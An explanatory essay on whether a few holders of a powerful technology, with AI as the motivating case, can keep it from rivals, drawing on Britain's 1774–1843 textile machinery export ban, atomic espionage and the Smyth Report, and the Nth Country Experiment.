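# Can a powerful technology held by a few be kept from their rivals?

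## What can leak from a technology, and how

Economists call steam power, electricity and computing general-purpose technologies because most of an economy or an armed force can use them. Such technologies sometimes begin with a few holders, who may try to contain them. Containment here means that a technology's holders (the states or firms that have it) can still use it while keeping it from rivals (the states or firms that lack it and have the means to pursue it). AI safety researchers also use the word for confining an AI system that acts on its own, which is a separate problem.

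Lead time is the time between the holder's first working version and the rival's. For most products it determines who makes money for a few years, but some people think it could determine much more for AI. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever has superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best human minds) will dominate whoever lacks it. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which the side with a 20- to 30-year lead in military technology beat the world's fourth-largest army. If automated researchers could do decades of weapons development in a short time, a fairly small head start might give as large an advantage.

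The usual name for this idea, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and means a lead big enough for complete world domination. People who favour racing tend to avoid the phrase. As *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* points out, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, writes of "robust military superiority" instead. Many people doubt the premise. *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, supposes that AI is "only" as important as electricity or the car. Edison got rich from electricity, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity.

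So we need to find out whether being first with AI would be decisive, and whether the first owners could stay ahead long enough to use their lead. The history of other technologies is much more useful for answering the second question.

### Two earlier attempts at an answer

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, began arguing about this in 2008. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of their predictions, quotes Yudkowsky's position that at some point there will probably be a "fast, local increase in capability", with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. "Local" implies that one project can pull away while the others stay roughly where they were, which can happen only if its advances don't reach them in time to help.

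Hanson, who had spent nine years as an AI researcher, thought the dispute depended on whether any big architectural innovations remained, meaning single design changes with very large effects. He had never seen such a change make a huge difference compared with other reasonable choices. In his experience, most of the work was getting many details right, and researchers mostly rediscovered variations on what others had already found. He also expected large AI projects to sell their output to the world.

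If Hanson is right that progress consists of many small details, no single leak would give rivals all of them. But rivals will be finding the same details on their own, and if the project sells its output, they can study that too. If Yudkowsky is right that one insight accounts for most of the progress, the holder has much less to guard, but one careless conversation might be enough to reveal it.

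Chapter 5 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of past technology races with the gap between the leader and the next project. *Superintelligence 7*, a reading-group summary of the chapter (KatjaGrace, 2014), summarizes the gaps as a few months to a few years. How much such a lead matters depends on how fast the technology is improving. If capability doubles every month, a project six months behind has one sixty-fourth of the leader's capability. If it doubles every two years, the same six months puts the leader only about 19% ahead. This is why Bostrom ties a decisive advantage so closely to the speed of the takeoff, the climb from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence.

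Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, wrote a reply that KatjaGrace published alongside the summary. He argued that new technologies usually spread throughout the world, or at most stay within one country or coalition in wartime. A small group that is ahead does further research more slowly than everyone else combined, and it generally earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. One reader objected that the team would only need to outmatch the world's armies. Christiano answered that even a 1,000-fold jump would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. The required jump shrinks as the budget grows, so by the same reasoning a project with a hundred billion dollars would need a hundredfold jump, which is still enormous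 but more plausible.

Neither attempt goes far into what "diffuse" involves. Bostrom's gaps record when the next project arrived, but a holder would also want to know why it took that long. A two-year gap could mean that a spy needed two years to get the plans out or that a second team needed two years to come up with the same idea.

### The parts of a technology

Some parts of a technology can leak while others stay secret. One example is an AI model that a company sells over the internet.

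- The **finished product** is the file of weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. Whoever has the file and enough hardware can run the model.
- The **design** is the model's internal layout, the training code and the recipe for the data.
- **Tacit knowledge** is skill that people learn by doing and that drawings and documents do not carry, such as an engineer's sense of which training run is about to go wrong.
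- The **inputs** are chips, electricity and data. An input that few can supply and that the technology cannot do without is a choke point.
- **Access to its use** is what a customer has, who types in questions and reads answers without ever touching the weights.

The value of each part varies from one technology to another. A rival who gets hold of one machine tool still needs the design, the materials and the skill to make a second. A copied file of weights works as well as the original, and can be copied a thousand more times with almost no effort. But the file alone may not be enough. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's summary, one reader asked why a group that could see the leader's code couldn't run it. Another replied that the code might be specific to the leader's computing resources, and the group might have different ones. In that case, the rival would have the design but lack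 the inputs.

A leakage route is a way for a rival to gain the technology or some part of it.

| Route | Example | What the rival usually gets |
|---|---|---|
| Theft | An employee copies the drawings onto a drive and walks out. | The design; with software, the product too |
| Purchase | A rival buys one machine through a dealer and takes it apart. | The product and some of the design |
| Capture | A military aircraft comes down on the wrong side of a border. | The product, perhaps damaged |
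| Hiring | A rival doubles a foreman's wages and moves him abroad. | Tacit knowledge, plus whatever design he remembers |
| Publication | A patent or a journal article sets out the method. | The design, or part of it |
| Observing its use | A rival trains its own AI model on the answers of a stronger one (distillation). | Behaviour to imitate, without the product |
| Independent invention | The rival's own engineers solve the same problem. | Everything, at full price |

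A rival that buys or captures a product gains little unless it can reverse-engineer it, or work out from the product how it was made. Independent invention is rarely fully independent, because knowing that a problem has a solution helps inventors solve it. After August 1945, for example, every government knew that an atomic bomb was possible.

Real leaks can also span more than one of these rows. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers at competing firms who get to know each other at conferences and then trade proprietary know-how when one of them is stuck, without anyone stealing, hiring or publishing anything. Von Hippel asked whether they would really reveal such things to a competitor's staff, and the answer was "quite uniformly yes in at least one industry".

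### One open route, or one missing part

How hard containment is depends heavily on how the routes and parts fit together, and there are two extreme cases.

If any single route can give a rival the whole technology, the holder has to close every route. Suppose there are *n* independent routes, each with a chance *p* of succeeding in a given year. The probability that none succeeds in *t* years is (1 − *p*) raised to the power *nt*. With five routes at 10% a year, the technology has a 59% chance of staying secret for one year, 35% for two years and about 21% (0.9^15) for three. Closing one of the five routes completely, which might cost a great deal, raises the three-year chance only to 28%. To have a 90% chance of keeping the secret for three years, the holder would need to get all five routes down to about 0.7% a year each.

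In the other case, the rival needs every part, so the holder only has to keep one from them. Suppose the technology has three parts and the rival has a 50% chance of obtaining each within some period. The rival then gets all three 12.5% of the time. If the holder concentrates on one part and cuts the rival's chance of obtaining it to 5%, the chance of the rival getting all three falls to 1.25%, and it is only 5% even if the other two parts are certain to leak.

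Most technologies mix the two, since a rival may need several parts and each part may leak by several routes. If each of three parts has five routes, and each route has a 10% chance of leaking per year, then each part has a 79% chance of leaking within three years, and the rival gets all three about half the time. If one of those parts has only one route, the rival's chance of getting all three drops to 17%. This is roughly the argument for guarding a choke point and worrying less about the rest.

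What a rival needs to obtain also depends on what it already has. For a state with enough chips, a stolen file of weights is almost enough by itself. A state with no chips needs both the file and the hardware, so the holder has two chances to stop it.

All of these numbers assume that the routes and parts are independent, which they aren't. One defecting engineer may know the design, the suppliers' names and the tacit knowledge. Such dependence can help or hurt the holder. If the five routes always fail or hold together, they are no worse than one route, and the holder's chance of keeping the technology for three years rises from 21% to 73%. If the three parts always leak together, the rival's chance of getting all of them rises from 12.5% to 50%. A holder who relies on the rival needing all three parts should therefore worry most about anything that could leak them together.

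The arithmetic also leaves out the rival's response. An intelligence service that finds one route closed will put more people on the others, so the 10% figures would rise as the holder's defences improved. A part is also seldom completely present or missing. A rival with the product can infer some of the design, and one who cannot buy an input may make a worse version at home. Even when a rival needs every part, lacking one tends to matter less given enough time and money, because the rival can try to invent it.

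### How fast ordinary products leak

In 1981 the economists Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published the first empirical study of what imitation costs in ordinary industry. They collected data on 48 new products from firms in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Competitors had already imitated 34 of the products, and the innovating firms supplied estimates for the other 14. Imitation cost covered everything from applied research to the start of manufacturing and marketing, including the cost of inventing around a patent.

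Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* reports that imitating a product cost, on average, about 65% as much as creating it and took about 70% as long. For about half the products, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% as much as the original. For about one product in seven, it cost at least as much. In many of those cases the innovator had a technological edge, often know-how from long specialised experience that patents did not disclose.

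Patents gave limited protection against imitation. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years. Patents raised the cost of imitation by a median of 11%, though by about 30% for prescription drugs. Two unpatented products would have been cheaper to copy if patented, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret.

Mansfield followed this in 1985 with data from 100 American firms on how quickly information reaches rivals. Rivals generally knew within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a new product or process. The details of what it was and how it worked generally leaked within about a year.

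Imitation time runs from the start of the imitator's own research, so the innovator's lead depends on when that research starts as well as on the 70%. If a product took five years to develop, a competitor who begins on launch day would have its own version three and a half years later. One who hears of the project and begins a year before launch could have it two and a half years after launch, though the 70% may well not hold for someone with no finished product to take apart.

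The study's figures may not carry over exactly to states guarding a strategic technology. They cover only legal imitation, so theft would push them down. They also come from commercial products, which do not attract the effort that a decisive weapon would. On the other hand, an American firm in the 1970s could buy its competitor's product off the shelf, and a rival state may be unable to. The kind of technology matters too. Mansfield, in *Microeconomic Policy and Technological Change*, cites economists who stressed that firms can often keep new processes secret, and says Du Pont's nylon would have been extremely hard to imitate legally. A Purdue University summary of recent work on reverse engineering lists tightly integrated systems and tacit knowledge among the things that make products harder to decode. A few years, sometimes much less, seems a fair baseline for how long a holder can keep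 a technology from rivals if it does nothing special to protect it.

### What the documents leave out

The best-known evidence on tacit knowledge comes from the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser. *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974) examines how knowledge moves through scientific networks, and Collins returned to the case in *Changing Order* (1985). Although the laboratories were reputable and written accounts of the laser existed, no scientist managed to build a working one from written sources alone. Everyone who succeeded had learned something crucial through personal contact, and nobody succeeded whose informant was a "middle man" without a working laser of his own.

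Collins (2001) defines tacit knowledge as what scientists can pass on through personal contact but have not set out, or cannot set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. He notes that when this knowledge fails to reach other scientists, an exchange of visits will often solve the problem. His example is a Russian measurement of the quality factor of sapphire, a measure of how slowly a vibration in the crystal dies away. Western laboratories took about twenty years to repeat it. The Russians had hung the crystal from a Chinese silk thread lubricated with pig grease, and the exact method was too subtle to describe. A Glasgow group finally succeeded after its members visited Moscow and one of the Moscow team came to Glasgow.

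Collins attributes only some of that delay to tacit knowledge, and governments were not competing over the sapphire crystal. But the Moscow group was willing to help, so a holder that forbids such visits should be able to delay its rivals for longer, provided it can also stop its own skilled people from leaving.

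## Britain's ban on exporting textile machinery, 1774–1843

Britain spent more than a century trying to stop its skilled workers from leaving. A 1719 law made it a crime to recruit British artisans for work abroad, and from 1774 to 1843 Parliament also banned the export of cotton machinery.

The ban protected the technology of the first mechanised textile industry. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and by the early 1800s British mills were weaving by power as well. A spinning frame only makes yarn, so it's a stretch to call it a general-purpose technology. The term works much better for the steam engines that drove the mills and for machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts for other machines. The historian David Jeremy compares cotton in this period to computers today in *The Invention and Diffusion of New Technology in the Global Cotton Industry*,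 because technical and organisational change was fastest there. By 1841 anyone could legally export a steam engine or a lathe, so by then the ban covered the most specialised part of the technology but not the parts that other industries could use.

### The laws

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1696 | Banned the export of machines for knitting stockings |
| 1719 | Banned the recruiting of artisans for work abroad |
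| 1749–50 | Set heavy penalties for recruiting and banned the export of tools for wool and silk |
| 1774–86 | Extended the ban to cotton machinery, metalworking equipment, models and plans |
| 1824 | Let artisans emigrate |
| 1825–26 | Kept the machinery ban, but officials licensed exceptions |
| 1833 | Listed the banned machines in a customs act |
| 1843 | Repealed the machinery ban |

According to an extract from a history published by Grove Atlantic, Parliament first worried about losing iron founders and watchmakers, and textiles became its main concern only after 1750. By then France was actively recruiting British workers. ERIH's *On Early Technology Transfer* describes how John Holker, a Lancashire exile, spent decades collecting tools and samples for the French government and enticing experienced workmen to France.

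The penalties were severe. According to an official notice in The Gazette, the government's newspaper, anyone who recruited artisans to work abroad faced a £500 fine and a year in gaol for each one, and double that for a second offence. An artisan abroad who ignored a warning to return within six months lost his property in Britain and his right to inherit, and legally became an alien. Anyone who exported tools forfeited them and was fined £200. A ship's captain who knowingly carried them was fined £100. A customs officer who let them through was fined the same amount and lost his job.

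By 1824 a parliamentary committee had concluded that the ban on artisans emigrating did not keep them in Britain. According to its resolutions, printed in Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, many able artisans had gone abroad anyway, and no law, existing or new, was likely to stop a determined one. The committee also heard that many British artisans stayed abroad because they wrongly believed they would be punished if they returned, so the law was keeping their skills in foreign workshops. Parliament repealed the emigration ban that year but put off a decision on machine exports.

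Officials then had to decide which machines to license. In 1826 William Huskisson, who ran the Board of Trade (the trade ministry), set the rule that they should license bulky machines containing a lot of raw material and hold back recent, ingenious ones. In a February 1841 debate, recorded in Hansard's *Exportation of machinery*, the MP Emerson Tennent complained that he had heard officials passed any machine with a driving screw an inch and a half across, which let very ingenious machines through as long as they were heavy enough.

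### How customs enforced the ban

The ban was hard to enforce because customs officers mostly watched goods coming in. When William Gladstone, by then head of the Board of Trade, moved the repeal bill in 1843, he explained that Britain had no general system of export duties and so had no staff to open outgoing parcels (Hansard). Officers who missed smuggled brandy at the port could still seize it inland, but they could not seize a machine that had already sailed.

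Exporters also took machines apart and shipped the pieces separately. Officers might seize some of the pieces, but few people wanted an incomplete machine, and Gladstone said that the original owners would buy the parts back for a nominal sum and export them after all. Other exporters lied about the contents. According to the 1841 debate, one man boasted of sending out 500 spiral cutters, which trim the surface of woollen cloth, as "chaff cutters", a farm tool. Another exporter who was refused a licence told the Board of Trade that his machine would leave the country within 24 hours anyway.

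In *Damming the Flood*, Jeremy (1977) found from Board of Trade records that the policy became increasingly contradictory and unenforceable, despite the great ingenuity of its officials. He found few documented cases of artisans lying under oath to leave Britain. One was Samuel Mearbeck, who reached Boston with his cutlery tools. According to *Export Controls During the Industrial Revolution*, a blog post about Jeremy's article, smugglers loaded heavy machinery at major ports and could buy insurance against discovery.

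The price of smuggling gives some idea of how often customs seized machines. In a pamphlet read out in the 1841 debate, the machine-makers put it at 10–25% of a small machine's value, 40–50% for a bulky one and 25% on average for everything in a cotton mill. A smuggler who took 25% in advance and repaid the full value of any goods seized would break even if customs caught one shipment in four. He also had costs to cover and wanted a profit, so customs presumably caught fewer than that.

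Most of this evidence comes from people who wanted the ban repealed. One of them, the MP Joseph Brotherton, estimated in 1843 that smugglers took out twice as much machinery as the £500,000 worth exported legally in the past year, but this was clearly a guess. The Spectator, which also favoured repeal, reported that even the witnesses for the manufacturers, who defended the ban, told the 1841 committee that machinery of all kinds left the country easily. By then the ban was working much like an export tax of about 25%, except that the money went to smugglers.

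### Three people who carried it out

Countries that bought machinery or learned of designs often made little progress without experienced British engineers and workers, so foreign demand for them was strong, according to Grace's Guide's *Expatriate British Engineers in the Industrial Revolution*.

By December 1789, the firm of Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, had bought spinning machines from other American manufacturers, had more made and put them in a shed by a waterfall at Pawtucket. None worked well enough to make money. That month Brown exchanged letters with Samuel Slater, who had just emigrated illegally from Britain. Slater had spent nearly seven years as an apprentice in Derbyshire to Arkwright's partner, Jedediah Strutt (Rhode Island Historical Society, *Almy & Brown Records*, 1980).

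Slater saw the equipment in January 1790 and, according to EBSCO's *Slater's Spinning Mill*, told the partners the machines were unworkable. Within about two months he and two local craftsmen had water-powered machines spinning on Arkwright's principle, though sources differ on whether he altered the old machines or built new ones. Carding, which straightens the fibres before spinning, took until December. The firm sold its first lot of entirely machine-spun yarn in June 1791 and opened a purpose-built mill in July 1793. Britain had been about twenty years ahead in water-powered spinning, but the firm closed the gap in about a year once a trained man arrived.

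Francis Cabot Lowell, a Boston merchant, had no such training. He toured English mills and memorised how their power looms worked. These were worth copying, since the National Park Service describes the looms then made in America as inadequate. But a power loom uses levers, cams, gears and springs to reproduce the coordination of a weaver's hands and eyes, and memory alone was not enough to build one. Lowell left Britain in 1812 and raised $400,000. According to Harvard Magazine, he did the complex calculations himself while Paul Moody, a skilled engineer, built the machine. Lowell's partner Nathan Appleton recalled, in a memoir excerpted by Powell's, that "many little matters" needed adjusting before the loom would run properly. They had it working in the autumn of 1814, about two years after Lowell sailed and perhaps ten or fifteen years after power looms had succeeded in England.

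Invention & Technology reports that Lowell's mill at Waltham, Massachusetts, which used copied British machinery, made cloth that was inferior to British cloth but cheap enough to survive when British goods flooded the American market in 1815. The economist Joshua Rosenbloom describes the United States as a minor textile producer in 1800 and the world's second largest by mid-century. By then American machine-builders led the world in ring spinning, a later and different technique.

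William Cockerill, a Lancashire mechanic, settled in Verviers, now in Belgium, around 1799 and built spinning machines for the local woollen manufacturers. He already knew how to make them, but the workers and suppliers around him had to learn. Because he sold machines rather than cloth, the industry that grew up around builders like him matters more than the date a mill first used his machines. According to Gladstone's figures, Belgium exported £69,000 of machinery in 1834 and £236,000 in the boom year of 1838.

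Continental machine makers depended on Britain for a long time. When Tennent visited a new machine factory in Hamburg in October 1840, he found an English director, English workmen, English tools and English coal. But owners of other continental workshops were starting to do without Englishmen and make their own tools.

### Whether to keep the ban

The machine-makers argued that the ban was creating their competitors. Foreigners who couldn't buy from Lancashire bought from Belgium, or learned to build for themselves. Gladstone had met an Italian buyer who took his orders to Belgium for this reason. The makers also reported that Zurich had given up building cotton machinery once Britain relaxed that part of the ban, because it couldn't compete with Lancashire. (People have made the same argument about modern controls on chip-making machines.)

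They also complained that a foreigner could not legally buy a finishing machine for spinning but could buy the machine tools to build one. Tennent compared this to giving someone the tree and refusing him the fruit. Mark Philips, the Manchester MP who opened the 1841 debate, added that the new tools did work that had once taken a long apprenticeship to learn. Some of the tacit knowledge that Slater had carried in his head was now built into tools that Parliament allowed to be exported. Philips was told that Britain was exporting enough of them each year to equip eight or ten of its largest machine works.

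The textile manufacturers also had reasonable arguments. The MP Charles Hindley argued that mill owners helped invent the improvements, which the machine-makers would then sell to the mill owners' rivals. He also blamed the Corn Laws, the duties on imported grain, for making British manufacturers compete with countries where food cost half as much. Better machines helped make up for that. Others pointed to Scotland, which had bought its first cotton machinery from Lancashire and soon made its own.

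Hindley thought the ban could work if every machine-maker had to submit a list of what he built, since the workmen always knew which machines were for export. Such lists might have caught more illegal exports than port inspections did. But other witnesses for the ban told the 1841 committee that an effective law would have to cover all the goods that could then be legally exported, including iron and steel. One of them also admitted that allowing exports to one country would mean allowing them to all, because the first buyer could supply the rest.

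The two sides also disagreed about how much the ban was worth. Gladstone said foreign-built machines cost 20–30% more than British ones. If trade were free, transport and import duties would offset most of that difference, so repeal would save a foreign manufacturer only 5–10% on his machines. Tennent's figures suggest a bigger gap. A new linen-yarn mill in Ghent had cost about £8 per spindle, against £4 10s to £5 for better machinery in Belfast, which is at least 60% more.

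But even those who opposed exporting machinery had put its cost at no more than 5% of the value of the goods. If a foreign mill paid 70% extra for its machines, its goods would cost about 3.5% more. The benefit of the ban was between a quarter and half of one per cent on Gladstone's figures. Either way, the ban was a small handicap for a rival with cheaper food and labour.

### Why most countries still did not industrialise

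After 1843 anyone could legally buy British textile machinery, yet most of the world did not industrialise for decades. *Codification, Technology Absorption, and the Globalization of the Industrial Revolution* (Juhász, Sakabe and Weinstein, 2024) tests one explanation, that a country could absorb the new technologies only if its people could read about them in their own language.

They built several new datasets on the late nineteenth century and compared industries that stood to gain from written technical knowledge with industries that did not. They found that countries with access to such writing shifted towards the industries that stood to gain and other countries did not, as we would expect if the explanation is right. This was true of colonies as well as independent states.

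That comparison alone can't rule out that countries with technical books were simply richer or better governed. So they turned to Japan, where the government that took power in 1868 quickly had a huge amount of technical knowledge translated into Japanese. The shift appeared in Japan only afterwards. An earlier version of the paper puts the threshold at about the amount of technical knowledge available in Germany in 1870. Japan went from exporting mostly unprocessed goods to specialising in manufactures in under fifteen years, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of the research, *Not Lost In Translation* (2024).

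The Japanese evidence is stronger than a comparison between countries, because a reform that helped every industry equally couldn't explain why these particular industries pulled ahead. But it comes from only one country, whose government was changing many other things at the same time. If officials also gave extra money or foreign advisers to the industries with the most to learn, that support would explain some of the effect.

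The result is compatible with Collins's finding that nobody could build the laser he studied from written sources alone, because books can be necessary without being sufficient. Slater needed no translator in Rhode Island, and he found craftsmen there who could make what he described. A smuggled spinning frame would have been much less useful in a country with neither the books nor the craftsmen, and Britain's customs officers had little to do with whether a country had them.

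## The atomic bomb and the uranium centrifuge

In 1945 the Soviet Union had the books and craftsmen that most countries had lacked a century earlier. It had some of Europe's best physicists and a large heavy industry, though the war had wrecked much of it, but it had very little uranium.

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, either plutonium or enriched uranium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb uses, and separating it from the rest takes an enormous factory. Plutonium comes from nuclear reactors, which also run on uranium. A country trying to keep the bomb from its rivals could guard the design, the fissile material or the skills of the people who had worked with both. The United States tried to guard all three, and had the bomb to itself for just over four years. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, dates the monopoly from the first American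 test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949.

### Secrecy in the Manhattan Project

General Leslie Groves of the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb with British and Canadian help. He chose remote sites for the laboratory that designed the bomb, at Los Alamos in New Mexico, and for the plants that made the fissile material, in Tennessee and at Hanford in Washington State. He also divided the work so that people learned only what their own jobs required. The government asked newspapers not to mention atomic research, and security officers listened to phone calls and read the mail.

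Scientists had begun holding back results even earlier. According to Bernstein's *Secrets*, a University of California team discovered plutonium in December 1940 and sent two letters about it to the journal *Physical Review*, but the details were not published until after the war.

Despite all this, Groves's security force caught no spies at Los Alamos, as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out in *Why spy?* (2015). Catching Soviet spies was only one of its jobs, and perhaps not the main one. Groves was very worried that Congress would find out what the project cost and cut off the money, so a lot of the secrecy was meant to keep information from Washington. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of finding spies and got on badly. The project also needed so many of the world's best physicists that it could hardly reject everyone with communist sympathies.

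The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi write in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a 1995 newspaper article, that Soviet intelligence had heard about Western bomb research by September 1941. Its best source was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and physicist who had fled to Britain and later joined the bomb project. In June 1945, a few weeks before the Trinity test, he gave the Soviets a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, at 19 the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, had separately offered his services. Others helped with the fissile material. Russell McNutt supplied plans of the Tennessee plant, and Alan Nunn May, who worked in Canada, handed over a tiny sample of enriched uranium.

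Spies made up less than 0.1% of the project's workforce. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a summary of Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, reports that they had passed on about 3,000 pages of material by September 1944 and, in a later account, about 10,000.

Compartmentalization is little use against a spy in the right compartment, but it did more to limit the damage in Canada. According to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a chronology of that year, Groves had kept the Canadians out of anything he thought really important, so the discovery of a spy ring there didn't worry him much. He leaked the story to the press in February 1946, which badly hurt the people campaigning for less secrecy.

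Money motivated very little of the spying. Fuchs had risked his life as a communist student in Nazi Germany. Hall said he wanted the Soviet Union to keep up so that nobody could blackmail it, although Wellerstein suspects that a teenager's ego was also a motive. These people were already risking decades in prison or execution, so heavier penalties probably wouldn't have stopped them. Codebreakers reading Soviet cables led investigators to Fuchs in 1949, by which time Moscow had everything he had taken from Los Alamos. The cables also exposed Hall, but the US government never charged him, partly because it didn't want to reveal in court that it could read them.

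### The Smyth Report

On 11 August 1945, five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US government published an account of how it had made the bomb. The physicist Henry Smyth wrote the account, and Groves had approved the rules on what it could include.

Groves had practical reasons for allowing this. Tens of thousands of people had worked on the project, and journalists were already asking them questions. An official account would show everyone the limits on what they could say. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly, officials thought they could not keep secret the basic science or the basic facts about such large industrial plants. Many people also felt that voters in a democracy ought to know about a weapon like this.

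Smyth described the scale of the effort, which methods of making fissile material had worked, and roughly how they worked. He left out the engineering details and wrote little about the plutonium bomb. Michael Dennis writes in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in a CIA journal, that the chemistry and machining of plutonium were among the project's real secrets.

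Groves thought a rival most needed the details. His critics thought the outline was more useful, because it tells a rival where to start, and he will discover the details as he works. *Red Cloud at Dawn*, Gordin's 2009 book on the atomic monopoly, mostly takes the critics' side. Soviet managers used Smyth's report as a guide to methods of separating isotopes, a checklist of problems to solve, and a textbook for the thousands of engineers and workers they were drafting into the project. Even Smyth's omissions helped, since a method he didn't mention had probably failed.

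The Soviets translated the report and printed so many copies that Alexander Solzhenitsyn, the novelist, got hold of one for two nights in a labour camp. The translation also shows how closely they read the original. The army's first edition contained a sentence about an unforeseen problem that had nearly stopped the Hanford reactors from running. Someone thought better of it and cut the sentence from the edition that Princeton University Press published in September. The Russian translators worked mainly from the Princeton edition, but their version contains the missing sentence, word for word. Cutting it may well have drawn their attention to it. (The British edition still had it, so the cut could never have achieved much.)

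### How much time the spies saved

The first Soviet bomb, exploded in 1949, was a copy of the one tested at Trinity. David Holloway, whose books include *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), wrote that on the best estimates the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That would mean the spies saved it two or three years. The Federation of American Scientists also cited estimates of about two years.

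Other historians are less sure. Soviet scientists didn't trust the stolen material and laboriously checked all of it, so Gordin's book leaves open whether they saved any time. He does think the material spared them a lot of uncertainty. Wellerstein also thinks the time saved is very hard to quantify, because the Soviets redid all of the work independently.

Holloway's figure seems to be an informed guess, but zero is probably too low, since checking a design is usually easier than inventing one. But a design is useless without fissile material. Wellerstein says that making this material is most of the work of building a bomb, and that the Soviets had to figure out the bulk of it themselves, even with some help from spies. According to Gordin, the uranium shortage, the state of heavy industry and the competing needs of civilians slowed the Soviet project most. If the plutonium was going to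 be ready in 1949 regardless, the American design saved time only if Soviet designers would otherwise have finished later than that.

The United States had worked hard to make uranium scarce. Through the Combined Development Trust, Groves controlled 97% of the world's known uranium, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Gordin writes that this significantly hampered the Soviets. But hardly anyone had looked for uranium before the war, because it had few uses besides making a yellow pigment. Once governments started looking, they found that it was reasonably plentiful. Soviet prospectors searched Central Asia, and over a few years American control of the known supply became much less of an obstacle.

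The spies also helped the Soviets get round the shortage. Enriching enough uranium from poor ore for the simpler type of bomb would have been slow and expensive, but the ore was good enough for making plutonium. The plutonium bomb is much harder to design, but Fuchs and Hall had both supplied the design. So the Americans lost some of the benefit of controlling the ore because they had let the bomb design leak.

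The Americans themselves badly misjudged how long they had. Gordin has collected their forecasts, some of which are below. The correct answer was 1949.

| Who and when | Forecast | First Soviet bomb due |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, September 1945 | 7–10 years at a normal peacetime pace | 1952–55 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist, October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| Groves, November 1945 | 15–20 years if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy | 1960–65 |
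| Senator Arthur Vandenberg, December 1945 | Perhaps 2 years | 1947 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists, 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| CIA, September 1948 | Mid-1950 at the earliest | Probably mid-1953 |

People with more access to secrets tended to give longer estimates, which were further from the truth. Groves was right about the obstacles. But he judged the Soviet economy by what it could do under normal circumstances, and Stalin was willing to force the whole country to work towards a bomb while civilians went short. Groves also knew more than anyone about the Soviet spies, yet he seems to have left them out of his estimates.

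Even a two-year delay in the Soviet bomb could have mattered a great deal. In 1948 Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South, but in 1950 he agreed. The historians Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev attribute this partly to his belief that the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans from intervening. He had other reasons, including the communist victory in China. Still, if the first Soviet test had come in 1952, the Korean War might have started later or not at all.

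### Cutting off Britain

In 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, usually called the McMahon Act. It barred American officials from sharing atomic secrets with other countries, including Britain, whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos.

Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, more than three years after the Soviet Union, even though it had better access to American knowledge. Dennis points out that both countries learned from Fuchs, but the Soviets had only his documents, while the British had Fuchs himself. He worked at their atomic research centre until his arrest in 1950. Yet according to MacKenzie and Spinardi, when British designers tried to copy the Trinity bomb, they ran into many practical problems and ended up with a significantly different bomb.

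Part of the delay came from politics and money. The British government didn't decide to build a bomb until January 1947, and it could not spend on Stalin's scale. But Britain still needed nearly six years from that decision, even though it started with much of the design and some of the tacit knowledge. This fits the view that the Soviet Union spent most of its four years on work that spies could not have done for it.

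The Act did little to contain the technology. Britain was an ally, and the Act could only delay it. The United States resumed cooperation in 1958, after Britain had developed both an atomic bomb and a hydrogen bomb.

### The Nth Country Experiment

By early 1964 the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France had all tested atomic bombs, and American analysts had started to worry about the "Nth country", the next one to build a bomb. The Livermore laboratory in California, one of two US nuclear weapons design laboratories, decided to find out how far such a country could get without access to classified information. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the surviving records, although government reviewers have blacked out most of the technical content.

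Livermore picked two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. A third, Robert Selden, joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. Their job was to design a credible weapon that would "give a small nation a significant effect on their foreign relations", according to the project's aims, quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*.

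They could read only unclassified literature, but they could use the laboratory's computers for their calculations. The organisers let them communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow from an experienced designer might have shown them they were on the right track. Even so, they reported several possible security leaks, both around the laboratory and in the published literature.

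The experiment was supposed to last a year but took about three, with the physicists working part-time. The total effort was three man-years, according to the final report. Dobson and Selden finished their design in December 1966. They could have finished much sooner with the simpler uranium bomb, but they chose plutonium, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore critics remarked that a real Nth country might care more about quick results.

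Dobson and Selden learned whether they had succeeded only after their final briefing at Livermore. James Frank, the weapons designer who edited the project's report, then told them that their bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. The bomb would have been too big for a missile but small enough for an aeroplane or a truck. Frank did not think that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of American PhDs in the subject.

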